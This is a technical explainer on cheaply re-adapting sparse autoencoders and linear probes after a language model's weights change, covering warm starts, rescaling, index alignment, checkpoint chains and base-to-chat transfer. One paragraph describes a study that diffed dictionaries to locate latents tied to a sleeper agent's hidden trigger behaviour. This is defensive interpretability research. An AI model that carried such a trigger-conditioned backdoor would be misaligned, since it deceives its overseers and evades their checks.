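# Cheap re-adaptation of sparse autoencoders and probes to updated model weights

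## Sparse autoencoders, probes and the labels attached to them

Sparse autoencoders and linear probes are two tools for reading what a language model computes internally while it processes text. Researchers fit either tool to one particular set of weights, the learned numbers that define a model. Developers usually change those weights later, by turning a base model into a chat model, training it to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, or simply training it for longer. Fitting a tool again from scratch takes compute or labelled data, so researchers have tried ways of adapting the existing tool that need less. Measurements can partly show whether an adapted tool still works. But people also rely on the labels attached to these tools, such as "this unit responds to legal text" or "a high score means a harmful request", and a label can become false even if the measurements don't change.

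A model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. The activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries. Much of the work on dictionaries and probes takes activations from the residual stream, which is the running sum of all previous layers' outputs (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). Early layers affect later ones only through this sum. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *Gemma Scope* that this is why small errors in copying the residual stream can noticeably worsen a model's predictions, while fairly large errors in copying a single layer's output have little effect.

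Activations are hard to read entry by entry because most single neurons respond to several quite different kinds of text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) recounts this finding from earlier research. Sparse autoencoders are based on the hypothesis that models represent meaning as directions, each a combination of many entries, and that only a few of those directions matter for any one token.

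### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. In the notation of Lieberum and colleagues, for an activation x:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by the matrix W_enc, adds an offset, and applies a sparsity rule σ that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder turns the few nonzero numbers back into a vector x̂, the reconstruction of x. The list f(x) is much longer than x. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, it has from about 16,000 to about a million entries. Each entry belongs to one latent. Latent j consists of row j of W_enc and column j of W_dec. The row determines when the latent fires (takes a value above zero) and how strongly, and the column is the direction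 that the latent adds to the reconstruction.

Two latents can add the same direction and never fire together, or always fire together and add unrelated directions. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that both can happen even under perfect reconstruction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a latent can have the right decoder direction and still almost never fire, because other latents keep outcompeting its encoder row for activation. Anyone comparing an old latent with an adapted one therefore needs to compare when they fire as well as their decoder directions.

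The sparsity rule comes in several versions. Early dictionaries used a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and added an L1 penalty (the sum of the latents' values) to the training loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_j(x)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on activity. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that this penalty pulls every value towards zero, including those that ought to be large. They instead use TopK, which keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, so the loss needs only its reconstruction term. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned cut-off and penalises the number of active latents directly.

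Suppose a toy dictionary for activations with two entries has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder rows equal the decoder directions, the offsets are zero, and TopK keeps one latent per token. Somebody has looked at the texts on which each latent fires and named the latents "French", "digits" and "contracts", in that order.

| Token from | Activation | Encoder output before TopK | Latent that fires | Reconstruction |
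|---|---|---|---|---|
| a contract | (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | "contracts" | (3, 4) |
| a French novel | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 1.2 | "French" | (2, 0) |
| a phone number | (1, 5) | 1, 5, 4.6 | "digits" | (0, 5) |

L0 is the average number of latents active per token, which is 1 here. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the dictionary's total squared reconstruction error divided by the total squared error from always predicting the average activation. The average here is (2, 3), the activations' squared distances from it add up to 16, and the dictionary's squared errors add up to 1, so the FVU is 1/16, or about 6%.

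Loss recovered measures something further downstream. A researcher runs the model three times: intact, with the reconstructions in place of the activations, and with zeros in their place. Each run yields an average next-token loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. Then

loss recovered = (L_zeros − L_reconstructed) / (L_zeros − L_intact)

On this measure, a dictionary that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%, according to *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). The scale is flattering because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. For example, if the loss were 2.0 with the model intact, 2.2 with reconstructions and 12.0 with the residual stream zeroed, the score would be 98%. Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 scored 98.2%,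 yet with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

These numbers don't measure what any latent means. In *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for dictionaries, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient". They note that an infinitely wide dictionary could in theory reconstruct activations perfectly with an L0 of 1 by storing each activation as its own latent, which would explain nothing. Experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) support this concern. Dictionaries whose decoder directions could barely change during training came close to fully trained ones on the loss-based measures, and sometimes beat them.

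### The linear probe

A linear probe is a simpler instrument. Somebody collects texts, gives each one a training label such as "safe" or "unsafe", records the model's activations, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score

s = w·x + b

comes out high for unsafe texts and low for safe ones. A threshold turns the score into a decision. Tsatsos fitted probes of this kind by logistic regression on 450 prompts, averaging the residual stream over each prompt's last eight tokens. The default threshold in logistic regression is zero, the score at which the estimated probability of "unsafe" is one half. Only the component of x along w affects the score; an activation can move any distance at right angles to w and the score stays exactly the same.

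A model update can change a probe's calibration without changing its AUC. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so it depends only on the ranking. Calibration here means where the scores lie relative to the threshold. Suppose two unsafe prompts score 1 and 2, and two safe ones score −1 and −2. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1, and a threshold of zero separates the two groups correctly. If an update raises every score by 3, the AUC is still 1, but the probe now flags all four prompts.

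Tsatsos moved probes unchanged from base models to distilled successors (models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning). AUC on an independent prompt set changed by between −0.015 and +0.042, while the share of harmless prompts that sound alarming and were flagged at the default threshold went from 29–42% to 38–68%. Checking only AUC would have missed the increase in false positives.

### Where the names come from

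The word "label" has two meanings in this field. A training label is the class that a person gives to an example before fitting or testing a probe. A latent's label is a short description that somebody writes after training has determined what the latent does.

A dictionary's latents learn what to respond to during training, so their labels have to be worked out afterwards. Paulo and colleagues run a dictionary over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fires. For each latent, they show a language model 40 short excerpts that activated it, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a description. They score the description by how accurately a language model can use it to tell excerpts that activate the latent from excerpts that do not. At their prices, writing descriptions for a million latents costs $200.

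Labels are approximate even before the model is updated, partly because they depend on which excerpts were used to write them. Descriptions written only from the strongest activations tend to be crisp, but Paulo and colleagues found that they often miss what the latent does the rest of the time. Excerpts drawn evenly across all strengths can make the description too vague. Some latents provide little evidence for a label. In one dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% per layer never fired in the 10 million tokens. Scoring catches only some bad labels. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" scored highly under an earlier method that hardly penalised descriptions for covering too much. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing free-text descriptions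 with a structured language, citing their vagueness, inconsistency and need for manual relabelling.

A probe, by contrast, gets its name from its training set. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that deliberately share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". "Unsafe" in XSTest means that a well-calibrated model should refuse. The fitted w may pick out that property or something that merely accompanies it in these 450 prompts. The probes flagged some benign prompts, which suggests that they respond partly to the appearance of harm.

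Because of this difference, routine checks can catch an outdated name on a probe but not on a latent. AUC compares a probe's scores with training labels, so measuring it again on the updated model tests the name, though only on the kind of text in the test set. L0, FVU and loss recovered don't use a latent's label. The automated scoring in *SAEBench* tests a new description written by the judge, not the old one. A good score after an update therefore means that the latent follows some describable pattern, but not necessarily the one in the old description.

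### What an update changes, and what to do about it

An activation depends on all the weights up to its layer, so changing those weights changes the activations a given text produces. The size of the change depends on the training. Tsatsos ran identical prompts through base models and their successors and measured the cosine similarity of their activations, where 1 means the same direction. It was 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation, but 0.9998 or higher for the checkpoints he tried that were produced by reinforcement learning alone.

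The toy dictionary shows how a latent's name can become wrong while L0 and FVU stay the same. An update might swap two activations, so that the contract token now produces (2, 0) and the French token (3, 4). With the old dictionary unaltered, L0 would still be 1 and FVU would still be 1/16, because the set of three activations is unchanged. Loss recovered could also hold steady if the model's later layers had changed to match. But the "French" latent would now fire on contracts, and the "contracts" latent on French. Real updates are never this neat, but Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, found that base-model dictionaries reconstruct chat-model activations fairly well while largely different latents fire on the tokens whose activations moved most.

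Training the dictionary further can also change what individual latents represent. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, consider a simplified, purely linear autoencoder whose decoder W has perpendicular columns of length one, so that its reconstruction of x is WWᵀx. If W is replaced by WQ, where Q is any rotation, the reconstruction becomes WQQᵀWᵀx, which is identical to the old one because QQᵀ cancels out. But the latents change from z to Qᵀz. A classifier that uses all of them can undo the rotation, but information that was in a single latent may now be spread over dozens. A real dictionary has less freedom to rotate, because its sparsity rule favours some sets of directions over others, and Gupte and colleagues claim only that the damage is possible. In their experiments it showed up clearly in one small model but not consistently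 in a larger one.

Someone whose model has just changed can reuse the old tool, retrain it from random parameters, or lightly adapt it. Reusing the old tool unchanged requires no training and keeps every name. Retraining gives a tool that fits the new model, but for a Gemma Scope dictionary it takes 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. It also loses the names, because latent 5,000 of the new dictionary has no connection with latent 5,000 of the old one. Light adaptation falls between these two options. It uses a warm start, which means that training begins from already trained parameters. One can either train the old dictionary briefly on the new activations or use its parameters to initialize a new dictionary. For a probe, the equivalent is to re-fit it with a handful of new training labels.

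Adapting a dictionary usually also keeps its numbering. Latent j of the adapted dictionary descends from latent j of the old one, a property called index alignment, so the old file of descriptions still lines up row by row and users are tempted to keep using it. Doing so relies on label continuity, the assumption that a latent or probe score still means what its old name says after adaptation. Shared ancestry makes this assumption plausible but does not guarantee it, and a return of FVU to its former level does not show whether the description of any particular latent is still accurate. We therefore need to distinguish what adaptation preserves from what its users only assume it preserves.

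## Starting a new dictionary from an old one

A warm start requires few changes to the training code, but some values in the old dictionary are specific to the old model and cause problems if left unadjusted.

### Copying, rescaling and restarting

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives pseudo-code for training a dictionary from scratch. It initialises the encoder and decoder, sets the decoder bias to the average activation, creates a new optimiser, and zeroes a counter of how often each latent fires. A warm start instead copies the encoder, decoder and both biases from the old dictionary, along with the learned thresholds if it uses JumpReLU, but still creates a new optimiser and resets the counter.

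An update can also make activations longer on average, while the copied offsets and cut-offs keep their old scale. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a cut-off of 2 and no offset, and a token gives it an encoder output of 1.5. If the updated model's activations are all 1.5 times as long, the output becomes 2.25, and the latent fires on a token where it previously didn't. Across a whole dictionary, this would raise L0. The fix is to run the same sample of text through both models, divide the updated model's average activation length by the old model's to get a ratio c, and multiply both offsets and every cut-off by c. If an activation has only grown by a factor of c, the same latents then fire as before, and the reconstruction also grows by a factor of c.

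One could instead divide the encoder rows by c and multiply the decoder columns and the decoder offset by c, which keeps the latents' values at their old size. But *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that the standard training recipe removes this freedom by holding every decoder direction at length one. Code that renormalises the decoder at each step would therefore undo the correction. With either method, a single ratio corrects only for a change in the activations' length, so training has to correct for any change in their direction.

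Most of these training runs use the Adam optimiser, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and sets each step from the ratio of the first to the square root of the second. The old averages describe gradients on the old model, so it makes sense to discard them. But on the first step after the reset, each average contains only one gradient, so the ratio is plus or minus one and Adam moves every parameter that has a gradient by almost the full learning rate, however small the gradient was. This step therefore changes a nearly correct dictionary as much as a random one. With 4,096 entries per direction and the learning rate of 0.0003 from *SynthSAEBench* (2026), it could turn a decoder direction by about one degree. Warmup raises the learning rate gradually from zero, which keeps the first steps small until the averages have settled.

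Fresh runs also use warmup, but for a different reason. *Specialization after Generalization* (2025), which trains a dictionary on image embeddings, uses 5,000 steps of warmup so that latents don't switch off early and get stuck. It also lets 128 latents fire per input at first, then reduces this to 16 over 10,000 steps. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly raises its sparsity penalty from zero over the whole of training. Starting with looser sparsity is probably a mistake in a warm start. Latents that fired only on narrow kinds of text can then lower the loss by firing more widely, and they may not go back to firing on the same text once sparsity tightens. Holding k or λ at its final value avoids this.

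The learning rate is more of a judgement call. Many schedules finish near zero (the one in *SynthSAEBench* falls to zero over the last third of training), so returning to the old peak can move latents further than the update requires, while a very low rate leaves the dictionary roughly where it was. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used a constant 0.0001 for both warm and random starts in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. Warm starts still did better, so they don't seem to need a special rate, though a tuned one might improve results.

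A latent that never fires receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so that loss alone cannot revive it. Chen and colleagues found that latents dead in the old dictionary tended to stay dead in the new one, but they had switched off the usual remedy to make compute easier to count. That remedy is the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, also used in *SynthSAEBench*, which gives dead latents a gradient by training them to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. The alternative is resampling. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) resets a dead latent towards the activation with the worst reconstruction in the current batch, unless more than 80% of latents are dead.

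Both remedies can leave false descriptions in the label file. Suppose latent 5,000 responded to French legal terms in the old model and stops firing after the update. Resampling makes it respond to something unrelated, but the file still describes latent 5,000 as French legal terms. Recording the numbers of revived latents and deleting their descriptions prevents this. It also helps to wait before declaring a latent dead, because the activity counter has started from zero. A latent that fires on average once per million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in any given million.

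### Why the loss starts low, and what training may then miss

The old dictionary usually reconstructs the updated model's activations fairly well before any further training. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that replacing activations with a Gemma Scope dictionary's reconstructions raised next-token loss by 0.863 in Gemma 2 2B, the base model on which Lieberum and colleagues had trained the dictionary, and by 0.886 in the chat version. Both increases are large, but the change of model accounts for less than 3% of the increase in the chat version. The test used ordinary web text, where a chat model is likely to differ less from its base than it does in conversation.

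Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. If the language model trains with learning rate η, its gradients are no larger than G, and its activations change by at most L times any change in the weights, then one training step moves an activation by at most ηLG. After n steps the bound is n times as large, so it supports starting from a recent checkpoint but guarantees much less about a distant one. The angle by which activations have rotated may be a better practical guide. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, cite experiments in which a dictionary from one layer was usable at other layers of the same model, but reconstruction got worse as the angle between the layers' activations grew. By that standard, the distilled models that Tsatsos measured need more retraining than his reinforcement-learning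 checkpoints, whose activations had barely rotated.

The drawback of a low starting loss is that training improves the existing solution and may never reach a different one. For example, the toy dictionary from the previous section has latents for "French" at (1, 0), "digits" at (0, 1) and "contracts" at (0.6, 0.8), and only one may fire per token. If the updated model has learned to represent program code at (4, 3), the encoder outputs are 4, 3 and 4.8, so "contracts" fires, and the squared error on code is 1.96. Training can reduce the combined error on code and contracts to 1 by turning that latent to about (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two. This improves the reconstruction, but the latent now fires equally strongly on contracts and code, and neither has a latent of its own.

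In a real dictionary, a rarely used latent might shift to represent code. But the latent already closest to the new concept fires on it first and gets the gradient, while a dead latent gets none. In a fresh dictionary of the same size, some concepts would also have to share latents, but training would determine which ones from scratch, whereas a warm start favours the concepts that were there before.

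Xu and colleagues fine-tune a dictionary forward through a model's saved checkpoints, so early dictionaries might use up capacity that later concepts need. To test this, they also ran the process backwards, starting from the final dictionary and fine-tuning it through earlier and earlier checkpoints. Latents formed along similar curves in both directions, which is decent evidence that the broad pattern doesn't come from the order of training. The test doesn't show whether a particular new concept gets a latent, because the curves track only the latents that a dictionary has.

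### Index alignment, and why fresh training lacks it

A warm start keeps the numbering of latents because gradient descent changes a dictionary's rows and columns in place and never reorders them. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, preliminary work from Anthropic, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used this to study a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They fine-tuned a dictionary of 256,000 latents in two stages, first on the sleeper agent's training text and then on the sleeper model, and repeated the process with the model introduced before the text. Because the numbering stayed fixed, they could match each latent by its number and compare its direction before and after the second stage of each path.

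On both paths, 169 latents rotated enough for the cosine similarity to fall below 0.7. The language model Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the trigger behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 randomly chosen latents. Checking rotated latents therefore helps narrow a search, but most of them had no visible connection with the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues also warn that the whole representation might rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model does.

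A latent's index in the old dictionary can't be used to find its counterpart in a dictionary trained from scratch. Reordering the latents doesn't change a dictionary's output as long as encoder rows and decoder columns move together, so training doesn't favor one order over another. Paulo and Belrose show that dictionaries trained from different random seeds differ in more than order, so matching their latents alone doesn't solve the problem. They trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same sequence, changing only the seed, and used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and decoder column were both matched to the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

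Dictionaries trained from different random seeds shared 42% of their latents on Pythia 160M, a small open language model, with about 32,000 latents per dictionary, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents are interpretable. One had a high-scoring description about abbreviated references in legal citations, while its nearest available partner, with a similarity of 0.44, was described as responding to punctuation. For comparison, a matched pair with a similarity of 0.75 consisted of two latents for the percent sign.

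These figures depend on the training setup. Overlap rose with longer training and fell as the dictionary grew. TopK dictionaries overlapped less than ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which more than 90% of latents matched across seeds in smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2. Even a shared seed may increase overlap. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every dictionary in that collection started from the same seed, and they suspect this explains why another group was able to match latents between neighbouring layers.

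Researchers also disagree about what to compare. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) describe a study by Song and colleagues that judged TopK dictionaries stable across retraining by their decoder directions. Nelson and colleagues then prove that stable directions aren't sufficient, because for some dictionaries two different encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while different latents fire on some of the same inputs.

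Anyone who retrains a dictionary from a new seed can therefore expect to carry over fewer than half of the old descriptions by matching latents, at least with large TopK dictionaries. The remaining latents need new descriptions. Paulo and Belrose kept the language model fixed, and updating it between training runs would presumably lower the overlap further.

### Chains of checkpoints

A developer who saves a model many times during training may want a dictionary for each version. Xu and colleagues developed a method for this called SAE-Track. Its central step is recurrent initialization, in which the first dictionary starts from random numbers and each later one starts from the dictionary of the previous checkpoint. They trained 57 dictionaries for Pythia 410M, covering the first 33 checkpoints and then every fifth. The first dictionary used 300 million tokens, the next four used 5 million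 each, and the rest used 15 million each. The total was about 1.1 billion tokens, while training every dictionary on 300 million would have taken about 17 billion.

Errors could build up along such a chain. If 15 million tokens aren't quite enough at one checkpoint, the next dictionary inherits the shortfall, and it inherits dead latents too. Small changes in a latent's direction also compound. Suppose its cosine similarity with its predecessor is 0.98 at every link. If each turn is independent of the last, the expected similarity between the first and the 57th dictionary is 0.98 to the power 56, or about 0.32. If every turn goes the same way, the latent is roughly at right angles to its starting direction after eight links. Comparing neighbouring dictionaries would not reveal this drift, so each dictionary needs checking against the original as well.

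Starting each dictionary from the previous one doesn't seem to have hurt reconstruction. Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary dictionary on the final checkpoint and compared it with the last one in the chain. The two had similar loss, explained variance and L0, and the chained one converged much faster. Some latents responded to the same token throughout, while others shifted to a different token or broadened to a concept. One latent initially fired on every use of "firm", including "hold firm", but by the end fired only when the word meant a company. Latents' directions kept changing even after their meanings had settled, so a latent's low similarity to its original direction doesn't by itself show that its description is no longer accurate.

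A single bad step can also disrupt a chain of dictionaries in which each starts from the previous one. Xu and colleagues found that early in the training of one small GPT-2 model, nearly all activations pointed in almost the same direction, and tracking became unstable around that point. Only one of the models they tried had this problem severely, and they advise analysing the checkpoints that come after it. They describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying how latents develop, and say they don't aim to enforce strict tracking of individual latents. Keeping an old file of descriptions usable would require stricter tracking than that. Starting every dictionary from the first one would prevent errors from passing along the chain, but each dictionary would then have to adapt to a larger change in the model.

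### A successor of a different width

Copying parameters fails outright if the new model's activations have a different number of entries, because the matrices no longer fit. Chen and colleagues get round this by fitting an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) in each direction between the residual streams of a smaller model A and a larger model B:

T↑(x) = P↑x + b↑  (from A to B)

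T↓(x) = P↓x + b↓  (from B to A)

The map from A to B and the map from B to A are fitted together on activations from the same web text. The loss adds the squared error of each map's predictions to the squared error of the round trips, A to B to A and B to A to B. Each chosen layer of A is paired with the layer of B whose activations correlate best with its own.

To apply A's dictionary to an activation of B, one can map the activation down, run the dictionary, and map the reconstruction back up. Each map only multiplies and adds, so the three operations collapse into a single dictionary for B:

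W_enc′ = W_enc P↓  b_enc′ = W_enc b↓ + b_enc

W_dec′ = P↑ W_dec  b_dec′ = P↑ b_dec + b↑

The number and order of the latents stay the same, so the latents are aligned by index across two models of different sizes. Rescaling by the ratio c is the special case in which P↑ multiplies by c, P↓ divides by c and both offsets are zero.

Without further training the result is poor. Chen and colleagues measured FVU and the rise in next-token loss when reconstructions replace activations, first for the original dictionary in A and then for the transferred one in B:

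| Model A → model B | FVU in A | FVU in B | Added loss in A | Added loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Part of the reason is that activations have 512 dimensions in Pythia 70M and 768 in Pythia 160M. P↑ maps directions from the smaller model into a 512-dimensional subspace of the larger space, so the transferred latents can't write anything outside that subspace until training moves them.

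Starting from a transferred dictionary can reduce the compute needed to train a new one. On the Pythia pair, Chen and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries for the larger model from transferred and from random parameters. The transferred start needed roughly 30–50% less compute to reach thresholds around 90% explained variance (an FVU of about 10%). The 50% in their abstract is therefore the top of a range for one pair of small models. They include the compute for fitting the maps, which is about 1% of a full training run for 32,000 latents, but they assume that the small model's dictionary and the stored activations already exist. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps can take more compute than it saves. They also fitted approximate trend lines of error against compute for both the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs. In both, the line for transferred starts is lower but flatter, which would mean that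 the advantage shrinks as training goes on.

Some latents transferred better than others. Chen and colleagues compared each latent's estimated effect on next-token predictions before and after transfer from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Latents for sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while latents for subject matter tended to transfer either well or badly. One latent in GPT-2 small switches off a later attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). After transfer, it did the same in GPT-2 medium but also had the opposite effect on attention there, which Chen and colleagues couldn't explain. A description of the latent written for GPT-2 small would still be true in GPT-2 medium, but it would omit this second effect.

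The same map can transfer a linear probe from A to B. A probe for A with weights w and offset b scores a mapped activation of B as w·(P↓x + b↓) + b, which is an ordinary probe on B with weights P↓ᵀw and offset b + w·b↓. Chen and colleagues tried this on the Pythia pair with eight classification datasets from *SAEBench*. They fitted probes to the small model's full activations and applied them unchanged to mapped activations of the larger model. On average, these probes performed nearly as well as probes trained directly on the larger model.

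They also tested probes that read only 1 to 50 latents, choosing those whose average values differed most between the two classes. Most of these probes also transferred reasonably well, but the unchanged probes did badly on the programming code and language datasets in both the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs. Re-fitting the probe on the larger model, using the same latents, brought accuracy back to about the level of a dictionary trained on that model. The latents evidently still carried the information after the transfer, but the probe's old weights no longer suited them.

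The exceptions may arise because the maps were trained on OpenWebText, a general collection of mostly English web pages with little code or foreign-language text. A related experiment on the Gemma pair fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues took directions that make a model answer in a chosen language and transferred them from the 2B model to the 9B model. The transferred German direction produced German answers 83% of the time, compared with 85% for a direction computed in the 9B model itself. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. Transfer tended to work better for languages that were more common in OpenWebText.

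All the pairs come from within one model family and share a tokenizer, and none of the maps were trained on chat-formatted text. Someone transferring a probe to a chat model of another size will therefore probably need some new training labels, particularly for kinds of text that were rare in the map's training data.

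## Briefly fine-tuning a base model's dictionary on its chat model

A chat model's activations usually have the same width as those of its base model, so the base model's dictionary can be applied to them directly. In July 2024, interpretability researchers took a dictionary for Mistral AI's open model Mistral-7B and trained it on 5 million more tokens to adapt it to the chat version, Mistral-7B-Instruct. It reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. Google later cited this result when it built its second collection of Gemma dictionaries. But how well the result generalizes depends on what text the 5 million tokens came from and how well the base dictionary worked before the extra training.

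### The base dictionary before any fine-tuning

The researchers first measured how much there was to repair. For each of three pairs of base and chat models, they trained one dictionary per model on text from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other writing. All the dictionaries read the residual stream at a middle layer. The researchers then ran each dictionary on both models of its pair. For Mistral, with about 131,000 latents at layer 16, they got these results:

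| Dictionary trained on | Applied to | L0 | FVU | Added loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | base model | 95 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 98.7% |
| chat model | chat model | 101 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 99.0% |
| base model | chat model | 126 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 98.9% |
| chat model | base model | 72 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 96.8% |

Measured by loss, the base dictionary is nearly as good on the chat model as the one made for it. Loss recovered makes the dictionary look better than it is here too, because zeroing this layer raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37. The base dictionary does worse in the other two columns. It leaves 39% of the variance unexplained instead of 31%, and it uses 25 more latents per token, even though extra active latents ought to improve the reconstruction. Moving a dictionary from chat to base works noticeably worse, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

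Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, gave similar results. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence from diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked positions over several passes. It reports that the latents of dictionaries trained on these models stay stable through instruction tuning. Its reconstruction scores aren't directly comparable with the ones above because the paper divides the squared error by the activations' average squared length rather than by their variance, which gives a better score whenever the average activation is far from zero.

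The base dictionary transferred very poorly in the third pair, Gemma v1 2B and its chat version, apparently because the two models' weights differ far more than is usual between a base model and its chat version.

Even the good results for Mistral and Qwen leave something out. The researchers had excluded tokens with extremely long activations, because the dictionaries reconstructed these very badly in the opposite model. For Mistral, the cut-off was about three times the average length. In every model, fewer than 1% of tokens exceeded the cut-off, and most of them were of a few kinds:

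| Model | Share of tokens excluded | Which tokens they were |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 0.05% | all the marker that opens a text |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 0.17% | 29% the opening marker, the rest within the first ten positions |
| Gemma v1 2B, base and chat | 0.19% | all the opening marker |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19% | 63% the opening marker, 26% the first newline, 11% paragraph symbols |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.22% | 53% the opening marker, 46% newlines |

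Even two tokens in a thousand can ruin the averages, because FVU adds up squared errors. If their activations are twenty times the usual length and the dictionary misses them completely, their squared error is as large as that from completely missing 800 ordinary tokens. The loss suffers too, because later tokens can draw on the opening marker through attention, so a bad reconstruction there can spoil predictions throughout the text. Anyone using the base dictionary unchanged would therefore have to skip these positions, and the researchers fine-tuned it mainly to remove that need.

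### The five-million-token recipe

The researchers changed little from the original training run, keeping the same learning rate and L1 coefficient. They raised the learning rate linearly over the first 5% of fine-tuning and lowered it to zero over the last 20%. The original run had phased in the L1 penalty gradually, but they applied it at full strength from the first step. They cut the batch size from 4,096 activations to 256.

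The smaller batch probably matters more than it seems to. Five million tokens in batches of 256 make about 19,500 updates, while 800 million in batches of 4,096 make about 195,000, so the fine-tune used 160 times fewer tokens but only ten times fewer updates. Because the learning rate was unchanged, the latents could change much more than one would expect from the token count. Fine-tuning on 5 million tokens with a batch of 4,096 would give only about 1,200 updates and might not produce the same result.

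The researchers evaluated the result on Pile text again, this time leaving the extreme tokens in. On next-token loss, explained variance and squared error, the fine-tuned dictionary came close to the one trained from scratch. Its L0 was notably lower, so it was if anything the better dictionary on these measures, reaching similar fidelity with fewer active latents.

This was one run, at one layer of one model. The researchers describe it as their first attempt for Mistral, with untuned settings that could probably be improved. The run also lacked a control that would help explain the lower L0. The fine-tuned dictionary was trained on 805 million tokens in all, the last of them in small batches with a learning rate falling to zero. The same training might also have made the base dictionary sparser on the base model, in which case the gain would have nothing to do with chat. *Null-step control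 for SAE feature drift*, a release of dictionaries and measurements, includes such a control, in which a base dictionary is retrained with the identical recipe on activations from the unchanged base model. Any change in the latents must then come from the retraining.

A larger gap is that the researchers did not evaluate whether the fine-tuned latents were as interpretable as those of the dictionary trained from scratch. They acknowledge this and say the method would be less useful if the fine-tuned latents were less interpretable. They also did not count how many latents had kept, changed or lost their old role, which they list as future work.

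### The chat model's activations on ordinary text

The "chat activations" used for fine-tuning in the original write-up are the chat model's activations on ordinary Pile text, with no chat formatting. The experiment therefore changed the model but not the text.

A dictionary trained on a base model can fail on a chat model in use for two reasons. Training has changed the weights, so the same text may produce a different activation. The text also differs, because chats contain turn markers, direct requests, and assistant replies, many of which were rare or absent in the dictionary's training data. Running the chat model on Pile text exposes the dictionary to the changed weights but hardly to the chat text.

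Suppose the chat model has learned a direction that matters when it is about to refuse a request. If Pile text activates this direction on one token in a million, then 5 million tokens contain about five examples, which is very few for training a latent. The dictionary could miss the direction and still score well on the Pile, because examples would be just as rare in the evaluation text. Testing on conversations could reveal the problem, but fixing it would require training on them too.

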